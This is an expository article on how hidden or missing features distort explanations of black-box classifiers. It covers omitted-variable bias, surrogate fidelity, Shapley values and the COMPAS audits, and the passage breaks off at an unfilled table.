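# Explaining a classifier when some of the features it uses are unknown to the explainer

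## What does it mean for an explainer not to know a classifier's features?

A classifier is a program that takes in facts about a case and returns a label or a score, such as whether a loan applicant will repay or whether a photograph shows a wolf or a dog. Many classifiers learn their rule from large collections of past cases. The rule is often too complicated for a person to read, or the operator keeps it secret, and such a classifier is called a black box. Explainable AI develops methods for working out why a black box gave a particular output. Most of these methods start from a list of features, the properties of a case that go into the classifier, such as income or age. The explainer, the person or method that produces the explanation, does not always have the full list.

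In consumer lending, for example, an applicant fills in a form with her income, debts and years in her present job. The lender's program adds a record bought elsewhere and computes a score from both. The US Congressional Research Service's briefing *Alternative Data in Financial Services* (2024) lists data brokers, earlier dealings with the borrower and information that borrowers share as possible sources of alternative data, and notes that online lenders often use such data directly in credit decisions. The CFPB, the US regulator of consumer finance, tells borrowers that a lender may ask for permission to read their bank transactions, and that such a request is one way for them to learn what data the lender uses.

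Published results may not help an outsider much. The CFPB released figures from one lender whose model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16% lower. The lender supplied the figures, and the CFPB did not replicate them. They measure the combined effect of the extra data and the learning method, so no one can tell from them which feature affected a particular application.

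### What an explanation should report

The lender's score is f(x, z), where x is the seen features, whose values the explainer has (the form), and z is the hidden features, whose values the explainer lacks (the bought record). An explanation of f should report how the score depends on its inputs, meaning which of them would change the score if they changed, in what direction and by how much. A local explanation does this for one applicant, and a global one does it for the whole classifier. An explainer who has only x and the scores can describe how the scores are associated with x, but this is different from how the score depends on x, because z also varies between applicants and may vary with x.

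The two descriptions can differ even when no feature is missing. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) counts a feature as important if knowing its value should change one's guess about the output, whereas the most common methods alter the feature and record how the output changes. For one patient in a diabetes dataset, aged 30 with a glucose level of 99, a classifier gave a probability of 0.235. Both approaches ranked glucose first, but age lowered the probability under the *Rule of Thumb* approach and raised it under the other.

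A predictive explanation can rank features that the classifier never receives as inputs. Rawal and colleagues deliberately used this property when they added race, gender and political orientation to the features in their explanation of a résumé filter, and found that all three had negligible importance. However, because of this property, a high predictive score does not establish that the classifier receives the feature as an input.

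### The tools, and two terms from statistics

A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a short decision tree, trained to imitate the black box and used to explain it. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, use the term "fidelity" for how closely the surrogate imitates the black box. Fidelity is the surrogate's accuracy measured against the black box's answers instead of the true ones. A surrogate that agrees with the black box on 90 cases out of 100 has a fidelity of 90%, however many of those 90 answers are wrong.

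LIME, one of the two most widely used methods, fits a surrogate around a single case. It generates random variations of the case, runs the black box f on each, gives more weight to the variations closest to the original, and fits a weighted sum of the features to the results. It picks the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where π is the weighting by closeness, L is the weighted mismatch between f and g, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. LIME gives the coefficients of g as the explanation.

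Shapley values, which the SHAP software family estimates, come from the theory of cooperative games. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over all orders in which one can add the features. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the formula for feature j among n features:

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

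The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the average output among cases that share this case's values on S. Suppose an invented applicant has two features, income and debt. The average score is 0.50 overall, 0.70 among people with her income, 0.40 among people with her debts, and 0.66 among people with both. Income adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.26 if it comes after debt, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.23. Debt subtracts 0.10 if it comes first and 0.04 if it comes after income, so its value is −0.07. The two values sum to 0.16, the difference between her score and the average. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), KernelSHAP, a common way of estimating Shapley values, is LIME with one particular weighting and no complexity penalty.

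A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the case that would reverse the decision. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from a standard German credit dataset. For an applicant who owns her home, has no other debtors on the loan and has a "critical" credit history, the decision is 0 if the amount is 836 or less and 1 if it is larger.

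All these methods rely on a list of features. A feature that is not on the list cannot receive a LIME coefficient or a Shapley value, and it will not appear in any counterfactual.

A proxy is a seen feature that correlates with a hidden one and can stand in for it in an explanation. In 2016, the software that chose areas for Amazon's free same-day delivery left out minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood had the service. Pedreschi and colleagues show how one could combine a rule about postcodes with public demographic data to get a rule about minority neighbourhoods. The combined rule describes whom the software excluded but not which inputs led to the exclusion, and the make-up of the population may be a proxy for something else, such as past orders.

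A confounder is a variable that influences both a feature the explainer sees and the classifier's output, so the two are correlated even if neither affects the other. Suppose people who lose their jobs tend to apply for several credit cards and fall behind on rent, and a lender's classifier uses rent history but not card applications. Job loss is then a confounder, and people with many card applications will tend to get low scores. An explainer who sees the card applications but not the rent history will give the applications as a reason for refusal, though withdrawing them would not change the score.

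### Four ways to lack a feature

**The operator withholds or adds inputs.** The lender does this, and so does COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Strictly, this is incomplete information, and it becomes confounding only if the hidden input also influences a seen feature or shares a cause with one. If the hidden input were a random number that the lender drew for each application, the explainer would miss part of the rule, but her estimate of the average effect of income would not be biased. A seen feature can also influence the hidden input. If a new address changes which record the broker returns, the record carries part of the address's own effect and does not confound it.

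It also matters whether the explainer knows that something is missing. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) covers cases where the list of features is complete but some values are missing. Its method gives each feature an extra value that means "could be anything", and the classifier's answer becomes a set of possible classes. The method works because the explainer knows the name and range of each feature whose value is missing, so an applicant who has never heard of the broker's record could not use it to account for that record.

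**The feature is in the input but unlabelled.** Guidotti and colleagues retell the case of an image classifier that was meant to tell wolves from huskies but classified an animal as a wolf solely because of snow in the background. The explainer of such a classifier has every pixel, so z is empty and there is no confounding in the inputs. But she has no labels for which pictures contain snow. Confounding can return when she explains the output through labelled concepts, which are properties that a person can name. If she has labelled thick fur but not snow, a winter setting may affect both the fur and the output.

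**A human decision maker may use information that nobody recorded.** A judge deciding on bail sees the defendant in court, but the file contains only age, charges and criminal record. If we treat the judge as the classifier, her impression of the defendant is a hidden input, and whether it is a confounder again depends on how it relates to what is in the file. Most of the literature on such cases instead studies how well an algorithm would predict what defendants do after release. For that purpose, *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) reserves the word "confounder" for factors that affect both the decision and the later outcome. The judge's impression may well be one of these, if nervous defendants are both less likely to get bail and less likely to return to court. It can therefore be a confounder when evaluating predictions even if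 it is only a missing input when explaining the judge's decisions.

**A common cause in the world links a seen feature to the output.** The lost job is an example, and this is the only case in which confounding is present by definition. It can occur even if the operator hid nothing on purpose and the seen feature is not an input. Collecting more cases does not remove the confounding, because the association between card applications and scores is real and a larger sample only measures it more precisely.

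Writers on these problems use the terms "latent", "hidden" and "unobserved" features, and "unobserved confounders", without always distinguishing the cases. The first three terms mean only that the explainer lacks some information. Calling a feature an unobserved confounder also makes a causal claim, which needs its own evidence.

### Three kinds of access

How much a hidden feature matters depends on what the explainer can do with the classifier, and mainly on who sets the inputs. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020) lists resources that various explanation methods use: data points with the classifier's outputs, prior knowledge about the data, permission to query the model, knowledge of the model's type, and the source code.

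An explainer with only audit data has a fixed set of cases, their outputs and some of the features. A common workaround is to train a mimic, a second model that imitates the first and that the auditor can query freely, and to run SHAP or LIME on the mimic. Rawal and colleagues worked with only audit data when they used scraped listings to repeat an audit of Amazon's product rankings by The Markup, a news organisation. They trained five mimics with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.72, but the explanations varied with the choice of mimic. On The Markup's own mimic, the most important feature was whether the brand was Amazon's, followed by the product's reviews. A mimic of the same type with default settings produced a different explanation, although its accuracy was also 0.69.

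Their own method needs no mimic. It also ranked Amazon's brand as the most important feature, and it found that whether Amazon itself was the seller mattered, which the mimics had not shown. These results show only which of the scraped features predict the ranking. If Amazon ranks partly by something that no listing displays, "sold by Amazon" could be a proxy for it. Regulators may be in the same position, since Rawal and colleagues read Article 74 of the EU's AI Act as giving authorities outputs on fixed data but not always the right to make new queries.

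An outsider can make queries that control some inputs by filling in the lender's form twice, once with an income of 30,000 and once with 40,000. If the lender looks up the bought record by name and address, and she keeps those the same, z has the same unknown value z₀ both times. The difference between the scores, f(40,000, z₀) − f(30,000, z₀), is then due to income alone, though it may not hold for any other value of z. If she also changes the address, the lender may fetch a different record, and the difference would then combine the effects of income and the record.

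When the explainer's queries control all inputs, she sets x and z herself. This removes confounding, because a lost job can no longer influence either one. LIME and SHAP assume that one can query the system on new cases. As Rawal and colleagues point out, they also assume that the system treats artificial cases as it treats real ones, and that its output varies when a few features change, which often fails when the output is only yes or no. By default, SHAP uses about 500 queries for each explanation and LIME uses about 5,000. A method can make all these queries without varying an input that its user did not list.

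### How the literature has stated the problem

At the end of their survey, Guidotti and colleagues noted that every category of work they had reviewed assumed that the features used by the black box were "completely known". They objected that a black box might link what a user supplies with other data sources, as the lender does, and asked how one could derive an explanation in that case. Earlier in the survey, they had asked whether the explainer can query the black box at will and whether she knows all of its features or only some, but they set both questions aside because the literature held too little material on them.

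*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), by members of the same group in Pisa, also assumes some knowledge of the feature space, in particular the range of values each feature can take. Pedreschi and colleagues called hidden features a "very challenging aspect" of explaining other people's black boxes and suggested adding open data from statistical offices to the explanation. That would supply more proxies but not the broker's record.

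The survey named *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, as a starting point on human decisions that rest partly on unobserved features. They study the related question of whether a machine would do better than a judge when a defendant's behaviour can be observed only if the judge releases him. Answering that question would not reveal which unrecorded fact influenced the judge. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also allows for a judge who knows more than the records contain, but it too evaluates algorithms rather than explaining decisions.

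Some publications from 2026 still assume that the explainer knows every feature. Popoola and Sheppard, who survey more than 300 publications from 2016 to 2025, define a classifier as a function on an input space X and the Shapley value as a sum over its features. Neither definition has a term for an input that the explainer lacks. The survey discusses proxies at length, but mostly for the reverse case, in which the explainer knows a protected attribute such as race and the operator has removed it from the model. Popoola and Sheppard also argue that no method that uses only inputs and outputs can certify that a model's reasoning is fair, because two models can agree on every case an auditor tries and differ elsewhere. That limit would hold even if the auditor had a complete list of features. *Position* (2026), which argues that explanation methods need causal assumptions, also describes what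 these methods explain as a function from X to Y.

*Rule of Thumb* removes the need for queries, which answers one of the two questions that the 2018 survey left open. Its formula still adds up contributions from the features in a dataset, so those features must have been recorded, though the classifier may not have used all of them.

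## How does a missing feature distort an explanation?

Suppose the lender's score is a weighted sum, f = a·x + b·z, where x is the applicant's income, which the explainer can see, and z is a rating from the bought record, which is hidden. Both features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ρ. If income rises by one standard deviation and the rating stays the same, the score changes by a, so an explanation of how the score depends on income should report a.

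The explainer has only incomes and scores, so she fits a straight line through them and uses it as her surrogate. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of x and f divided by the variance of x, and the variance of x is 1:

slope = Cov(x, a·x + b·z) = a·Var(x) + b·Cov(x, z) = a + b·ρ

The second term, b·ρ, is the omitted-variable bias, which equals the hidden feature's weight multiplied by its correlation with the seen feature. If people with higher incomes tend to have better records, the slope includes part of the record's effect as well as income's. R² measures the surrogate's fidelity as the share of the variation in the scores that the line reproduces. Here it is (a + bρ)² / (a² + b² + 2abρ).

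| a | b | ρ | Slope on x alone | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.65 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |

In the first row, income appears to matter more than twice as much as it does. In the second row, x could be the applicant's existing debts, which lower the score. People with larger debts may also have longer repayment records, which raise the score, so the slope is slightly positive. An applicant who relied on this explanation and borrowed more would lose a full point for each standard deviation of added debt, although the explainer could take the very low R² as a warning. In the third row, x gets a slope of 1.2 even though the classifier does not use it.

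With several seen features, the bias in each slope is b times that feature's coefficient in a regression of z on all the seen features. A feature's slope can therefore be biased even if the feature is uncorrelated with z. Suppose x₁ and z are uncorrelated, but a second seen feature, x₂, has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. If b = 2, a regression on the two seen features overstates the slope of x₂ by 1.33 and understates the slope of x₁ by 0.67.

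A more flexible surrogate does not help. According to *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a surrogate that has only a subset S of the features approximates E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average output among cases with the same values for those features. If x and z are normally distributed, the average z among people with income x is ρx, so their average score is (a + bρ)x. A neural network fitted to income alone would approach the same line.

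LIME's method of fitting its surrogate does not cause the distortion either. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) proves that when LIME has all the features of a linear black box, its average coefficients are proportional to the black box's partial derivatives, which here are a and b. An explainer who trains a linear mimic on x alone and runs LIME on the mimic gets a coefficient proportional to a + bρ.

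### High fidelity is no defence

In the fourth row, the surrogate has the wrong slope for its only feature but reproduces 90% of the variation in the scores. If x and z are normally distributed and the lender approves everyone with a score above zero, a surrogate that approves everyone with x above zero matches about 90% of the lender's decisions. In the last row, the slope is exactly right but R² is only 0.20, because most of the variation comes from a feature the surrogate lacks.

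Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be wrong. In their example, two features are always equal. The black box returns 1 when the second feature is at least zero, and the explanation returns 1 when the first is at least zero. The explanation and the black box agree on every case in the data but use different features.

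They then tested the idea on bail decisions, using records of about 32,000 defendants with 37 features each. They asked 47 law students which features a bail classifier should and should not use. The students most clearly wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier jail stays and earlier failures to appear in court. The researchers built a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two wanted features. Its accuracy was 83.28%. They then fitted three explanations to its outputs, each made of short if-then rules.

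| What participants saw | Race and gender | The two wanted features | Fidelity | Share who would trust the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The second and third explanations differ in whether the method could use race and gender, and withholding them lowered fidelity by 0.7 percentage points. The third explanation also contains two features that the classifier doesn't use, as in the rows of the first table where a is 0. The share of participants willing to deploy the classifier was nearly nine times as high with the third explanation as with the second, although the researchers had told everyone that the explanations were correlational, not causal.

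Only 41 people took part, about ten for each version, so the percentages are rough. The researchers also had race and gender in their data and left them out on purpose. But an explainer whose data lack those columns would fit rules under the same restriction, and a fidelity of 98% would give her no reason to suspect it. In a small follow-up, six other participants could ask for explanations broken down by race or gender, and only one of them trusted the classifier, but such explanations are possible only if someone has recorded race and gender.

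Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, make the more general point that an explanation model often depends on different variables from those the black box uses, because variables correlate. Their example is an analysis of COMPAS.

### More data does not help

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) studies audits that regress an insurer's prices on the features the auditor has, when the pricing formula may also use variables the auditor does not observe. It proves that as the sample grows, the estimated coefficients converge to those of the best linear approximation to the price. In the first row of the table, the approximation's coefficient is 2.2, so a larger sample brings the explainer's estimate closer to 2.2 rather than to 1.

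They also show that the usual standard errors are invalid in such audits. The standard formula treats the gap between a price and the regression line as random noise, but a pricing program usually returns the same price for the same profile. In data on 34 car insurers in Illinois, correcting the formula changed standard errors by a factor of up to 2.6, and it could raise some and lower others within the same audit. The correction changes only the standard error, so the estimate would still be 2.2.

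The underlying difficulty is one of identification, which means that different classifiers can produce exactly the same data. Let x and z each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let them agree in 90% of cases. Classifier A outputs z and ignores x. Classifier B outputs x, except that an independent hidden input flips the answer 10% of the time. Both classifiers give this distribution:

| | Output 0 | Output 1 |
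|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 45% | 5% |
| x = 1 | 5% | 45% |

If the hidden input stays the same, changing x never changes classifier A's output and always changes classifier B's. An explainer that sees only x and the outputs would have no evidence about which classifier it was explaining, however many cases it collected. The surrogate "output equals x" has a fidelity of 90% for both classifiers, but it describes only classifier B.

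Writers on causality describe this as a gap between levels of a ladder. In *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), the lowest level covers questions about what to expect after seeing x, the next covers what would happen if someone set x, and the top covers what would have happened in a particular case if x had been different. Answering a question requires information from its own level or a higher one, and audit data belong to the lowest level.

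*The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures how much information is missing between the levels. In one construction, each of n variables can be 0 or 1. The first is set by a fair coin flip, and every other variable copies one variable before it. However the copying is arranged, the variables are all 0 half the time and all 1 the other half. But there are n^(n−1) possible arrangements, or a billion for ten variables, and each gives different answers about what would happen if someone set a variable by hand.

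These examples are extreme because the variables never differ. Emadi also shows that the gap between the two lower levels nearly closes if one knows which variables influence which, every combination of values occurs, and the sources of noise are independent, which rules out hidden common causes. Another of Emadi's constructions does have hidden common causes, and the missing information there grows in proportion to the number of variables even if one knows the causal graph over the observed variables.

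Some methods choose the most plausible explanation among those that fit the data. In *ExplainerPFN*, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026) train a neural network to estimate Shapley values from a table of cases and a classifier's outputs, without querying the classifier. Different models can give identical predictions but have different Shapley values, so the method returns an average over the kinds of model used in its training. They report that it performs about as well as surrogates given two to ten true SHAP explanations as examples.

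The method's training data was made by generating artificial datasets, keeping some of the variables as features and training a classifier on those features. Every classifier in training therefore used only the inputs in its table. The possibilities the method averages over don't include Classifier A, which uses an input missing from the table.

Rawal and colleagues describe the same problem for mimics. Their five mimics of Amazon's ranking were an example of what they call a Rashomon set, a group of models that predict alike but work differently. They point out that explaining a mimic with SHAP involves two approximations, because the mimic approximates the original system and SHAP then approximates the mimic. A missing feature distorts the first approximation, so computing the mimic's Shapley values exactly would not remove the error.

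### When the larger number is the right answer

Whether 2.2 is a mistake depends on the question and on why x and z are correlated. Suppose x measures something about the applicant's address, and moving changes which record the broker returns, so that raising x by one standard deviation raises z by 0.6 on average. A move that raises x by that much then raises the score by 2.2 on average, 1 directly and 1.2 through the record. If a common cause produces the correlation instead, the same move raises the score by 1, even though the data are the same in both cases.

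*Trying to Outrun Causality with Machine Learning* (2022) uses a simulation to show that leaving out a feature can improve the answer to a causal question. In the simulation, a variable X affects an outcome Y through an intermediate variable, D. X appeared important in a linear regression and in a neural network's Shapley values only after D and one other variable were removed. Also removing G, which D influences, allowed the regression to estimate the effect of X without bias. The importances from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, remained hard to interpret throughout. The simulation concerns the causes of an outcome in the world, but the full list of features is still the right starting point for finding out which inputs a classifier uses.

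Shapley values raise a similar choice even when the explainer has every feature. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two definitions of v(S) in the Shapley formula. The observational version, used so far, averages over cases that share the values in S. The interventional version sets those values and breaks their correlation with the other features. In the third row of the first table, the classifier ignores x, and an applicant with x = 1 and z = 1 scores 2. In the observational version, x adds 1.2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after z, so its Shapley value is 0.6, and z gets 1.4. In the interventional version, x gets 0 and z gets 2. If z is hidden, a surrogate on x alone gives x 1.2, twice its observational value with both features present.

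Chen and colleagues found this effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They then included body mass index in the explanation, although the model did not use it. The interventional version gave body mass index no importance. The observational version gave it some importance and gave the other features less.

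They then compared the uses of the two versions. For a model of loan default, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with the average value. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more, so it would be the better guide for an applicant who wants a different decision. In a second test, they took gene data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They found more of the 40 with the observational ranking, because the fitted model had kept some genes and dropped others correlated with them.

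They conclude that the choice depends on the purpose, and that the interventional version is usually right for explaining a model. An explainer who cannot see one of the features does not have this choice. She can compute the observational version for the features she sees from her data, but the interventional version depends on *a*.

A missing feature can also make a feature the classifier uses look irrelevant. For example, the slope is zero when a = −1.2, b = 2 and ρ = 0.6. This matters for interpreting a test by Rawal and colleagues, who altered a diabetes dataset so that age was uncorrelated with the disease and trained a classifier on it. Their own method gave age negligible importance, while SHAP and LIME gave it some. They count this as an error by SHAP and LIME, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn about diabetes. But a classifier may use age in combination with other features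 even when age alone predicts nothing, and in that case SHAP and LIME would be correct about the classifier.

### Putting the feature back, or a substitute for it

If an auditor later obtains the hidden feature, she can measure the bias by rerunning the regression with that feature included. In the first row of the table, the slope on x would fall from 2.2 to 1, so the bias is 1.2. Regulators' tests for proxy discrimination work the same way. The auditor runs one regression without the protected attribute, such as race, and one with it, and checks how far another feature's coefficient moves.

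Huang and Hooker applied the test to the 34 Illinois insurers. The usual calculation, which treats the two regressions as independent even though both use the same prices, flagged none of them. With the corrected formula, the shift was statistically significant for all 34, and for 16 it also exceeded the threshold for practical importance. The data were zip-code averages with proxies for the protected attributes, and Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of their method.

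A change in one feature's coefficient when another feature is removed does not show which of the two is the proxy. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) gives the example of ridge regression, a method that discourages large coefficients, applied to two features that carry the same information. Each feature gets a coefficient of 0.5 when both are present, and either one gets a coefficient of 1 when it is alone. An auditor will therefore conclude that whichever feature they start with is a proxy for the other.

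Removing a feature can greatly change the SHAP values of another feature correlated with it. *Accurate predictive model of band gap with selected important features* (2025) describes an 18-feature model that predicts band gap, an electrical property of materials. Two of the features, σ(Z) and σ(m), are strongly correlated, but their SHAP values had opposite signs. Leaving σ(Z) out of the analysis reduced the importance of σ(m) from 0.67 to 0.03 and lowered its rank from 3rd to 15th. The running example behaves similarly if the two weights nearly cancel. With a = 1, b = −1 and ρ = 0.95, the slope on x alone is 0.05.

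The paper concludes that correlated features inflate each other's importance and recommends removing them before the analysis. That advice suits someone looking for a simple set of predictors. However, the model changed along with its feature set, so the figure of 0.03 does not describe how the original 18-feature model used σ(m). An explainer who lacked σ(Z) while the model still used it could unknowingly make the same mistake.

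Explanation methods make errors even when no feature is missing, so any test that withholds features also needs a comparison with all features present. Attributing the whole error to the missing feature would overstate its effect. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) tested several methods on decision trees for artificial problems with known answers. In one problem, only one of two features mattered, but LIME and another surrogate method gave both similar importance. No method matched the correct importances on average across all the datasets.

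Auditors often estimate the hidden feature, z. Suppose the estimate has a correlation of 0.8 with z. If its errors are unrelated to income, adding the estimate to the regression reduces the slope on income from 2.2 to 1.56, which leaves nearly half of the bias. If its errors are related to income, and the estimate has a correlation of 0.9 with income as a result, adding it changes the slope to −0.26, which reverses the sign.

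*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds a related problem in audits that infer race instead of observing it. When inferred race enters the regression as a category, its coefficients become weighted mixtures of the effects for different groups, and the estimated disparity can be too small or too large. The direction of the error depends on how mistakes about race relate to geography and income, so an auditor cannot assume that her estimate is a lower limit. The paper recommends treating such tests as a diagnostic, not a definitive measure of discrimination.

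### When the hidden feature is unrelated to the seen ones

The omitted-variable bias disappears if the hidden feature is uncorrelated with every seen feature and the score is a simple sum. The explainer then estimates a correctly, as in the last row of the table, but she still doesn't know how much the hidden feature contributes to each person's score. If she sees only decisions, this missing information matters even for questions about income. Suppose the lender approves anyone for whom x + 2z is above zero. An applicant with z = 2 will get the loan at any income above −4 on the standard scale, which includes almost everyone. A higher income makes approval more likely for applicants in general, but telling this applicant so would be useless to her.

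If a missing feature interacts with a known one, an explanation can get even the direction of the known feature's effect wrong for some people. Let f = x + 2xz, where z is unknown to the explainer, independent of x, and standard normal. The slope on x alone is 1, which is the correct average effect. But raising x by one changes a particular person's score by 1 + 2z, which is negative when z is below −0.5, as it is for about 31% of applicants. A local explanation based on the average would give these applicants the wrong sign for the effect of x.

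The extreme case is a classifier that outputs x XOR z (exclusive or), which is 1 when x and z differ and 0 when they are the same. Suppose the missing feature z is a fair coin toss, independent of x. Changing x would then reverse the output for every person. But the output is 1 half the time whatever the value of x, so x has no correlation with the output and no average effect, and a surrogate fitted to x alone can do no better than chance.

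A classifier that outputs z also outputs 1 half the time for each value of x, but changing x never changes anyone's output. Even an experiment that assigned x at random to a large number of people could not distinguish this classifier from the previous one, since each group would receive equal numbers of ones and zeros under either. Emadi uses XOR to build a family of 2^m models, each with 2m variables, that predict the same results for every experiment of this kind but differ on what would have happened to individuals.

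*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) offers a way to tell which questions this problem can affect. It separates causal questions that require only the distribution of outputs under each value of x taken separately, such as the size of an average effect, from those that require knowing how the outputs under different values are related for the same person. "Would she have got the loan with a higher income?" is a question of the second kind, and no average can answer it without further assumptions.

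## What went wrong when outsiders tried to explain COMPAS?

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, now trading as equivant, developed it and keeps the formula secret. The program uses a 137-item questionnaire, with some answers given by the defendant and some taken from criminal records. It computes separate raw scores for general and violent reoffending, then converts each to a number from 1 to 10 by comparison with a local population. Broward County in Florida uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The outsiders could not submit invented defendants to the program, so they all worked from audit data.

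### ProPublica's regression

In 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, tested whether COMPAS was biased against black defendants. As *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, its reporters got the scores of 18,610 people from the county sheriff through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. They found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

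They then fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants to estimate the probability of getting a medium or high score instead of a low one. A logistic regression adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into a probability.

| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Black (compared with white) | 0.477 |
| Under 25 (compared with 25 to 45) | 1.308 |
| Over 45 (compared with 25 to 45) | −1.356 |
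| Each prior offence | 0.269 |
| Female | 0.221 |
| Current charge is a misdemeanour | −0.311 |
| New offence within two years of the score | 0.686 |

The starting value of −1.526 corresponds to a 17.9% chance of a higher score for a white man aged 25 to 45 who has no prior offences, faces a felony charge and does not reoffend within two years. For a black man with the same record, the total is −1.049 and the chance is 25.9%, which is 1.45 times as high. ProPublica therefore reported that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after controlling for the other features. ProPublica's figure applies only to this baseline defendant. If both men have five prior offences, the chances are 45% and 57%, a ratio of only 1.26. A similar regression for the violent score, on 4,020 people, gave a figure of 77%.

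ProPublica also compared the scores with what defendants did later. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score.

Northpointe replied the same year. In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, the company says it analysed ProPublica's samples and "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. It based its defence on accuracy equity, meaning the score ranks risk about equally well in each group, and on predictive parity, meaning people with the same score reoffend at about the same rate in each group. ProPublica's own figures come close to meeting both standards. The score correctly ranked 62.5% of pairs of white defendants and 62.3% of pairs of black defendants. Among defendants with higher scores, 59% of white and 63% of black defendants reoffended. Because black defendants in the data reoffended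 more often overall (51% against 39%), the score could come close to the company's standards and still produce the unequal error rates that ProPublica reported.

This part of the dispute compares scores with later behaviour, so people could take part without knowing the inputs. The inputs do matter if one reads ProPublica's regression as an account of how COMPAS works, because the regression leaves out education and employment. Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system* notes that Northpointe disclosed that both were among the factors, though it refused to share its calculations.

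### The missing questionnaire items

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reopened the question of what the score depends on. They began with Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which describes each raw score as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and several subscales. A subscale is a summary of related questionnaire items. The guide's formula for the violent score, with a separate weight w for each term, is:

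score = −w₁·(age) − w₂·(age at first arrest) + w₃·(history of violence) + w₄·(vocation and education) + w₅·(history of noncompliance)

The guide lists the items in each subscale but doesn't describe how the program combines them. Rudin and colleagues added probation records from the county clerk to ProPublica's data and counted how many of the items they could compute.

| Subscale | Score it enters | Items available |
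|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | General | 4 of 4 |
| History of noncompliance | Violent | 3 of 5 |
| History of violence | Violent | 8 of 9 |
| Vocational/educational | Both | 0 of 12 |
| Substance abuse | General | 0 of 10 |

Each score uses 26 items besides the two ages. Outsiders had data on 4 of these items for the general score and 11 for the violent score, but none on work, schooling or drugs.

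The documented formula also casts doubt on what ProPublica's weights mean. It has no term for race or sex, and according to an earlier version of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), the scores do not include the current charge either. Yet race, sex and the current charge all have statistically significant weights in the regression. So does a new offence within two years, which had not happened when the program computed the score, and its weight is larger than that of race. Part of that weight could be an effect of the score, if a high score led to detention and detention made later offences more likely. The rest must reflect information that raised the scores of people who went on to reoffend, and that the regression lacked or recorded too coarsely.

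ProPublica had good reason to include later offences in its regression. It wanted to know whether defendants who went on to behave alike had received similar scores, and the results are evidence that they had not. But the regression's weights can't be read as COMPAS's own, because COMPAS scored the defendants before those offences happened.

Rudin and colleagues make the same objection about age. If age correlates with survey answers that outsiders do not have, a surrogate's estimate of the effect of age will include omitted-variable bias. They apply this objection to two other attempts to explain COMPAS from ProPublica's features. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018) used linear models. Tan and colleagues (2018), who also devised a test for missing features, used a model that adds up a flexible curve for each feature. Rudin and colleagues suspect that this form is right, but flexible curves do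 not remove the bias.

*It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes how papers on algorithmic fairness commonly use ProPublica's dataset as a benchmark, because researchers compare new methods on the data that earlier work used. Anyone who uses this dataset to explain the COMPAS score lacks the vocational and substance-abuse items.

### Reading the age effect from the lowest scores

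Rudin and colleagues tried to recover the effect of age without the hidden items. Their method uses the lowest score at each age instead of the average.

Suppose the score is the sum of an age term, g(age), and a term for everything else. Suppose also that the second term is never negative, because a criminal record or a drug problem can only raise the score. Then nobody of a given age can score below g(age). If the second term is zero for at least one person of each age, the lowest score at each age equals g(age).

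Nine invented defendants illustrate this. The true age term is −0.05 times age, and the hidden term is larger on average for younger people.

| Age | Age term | Hidden terms | Scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
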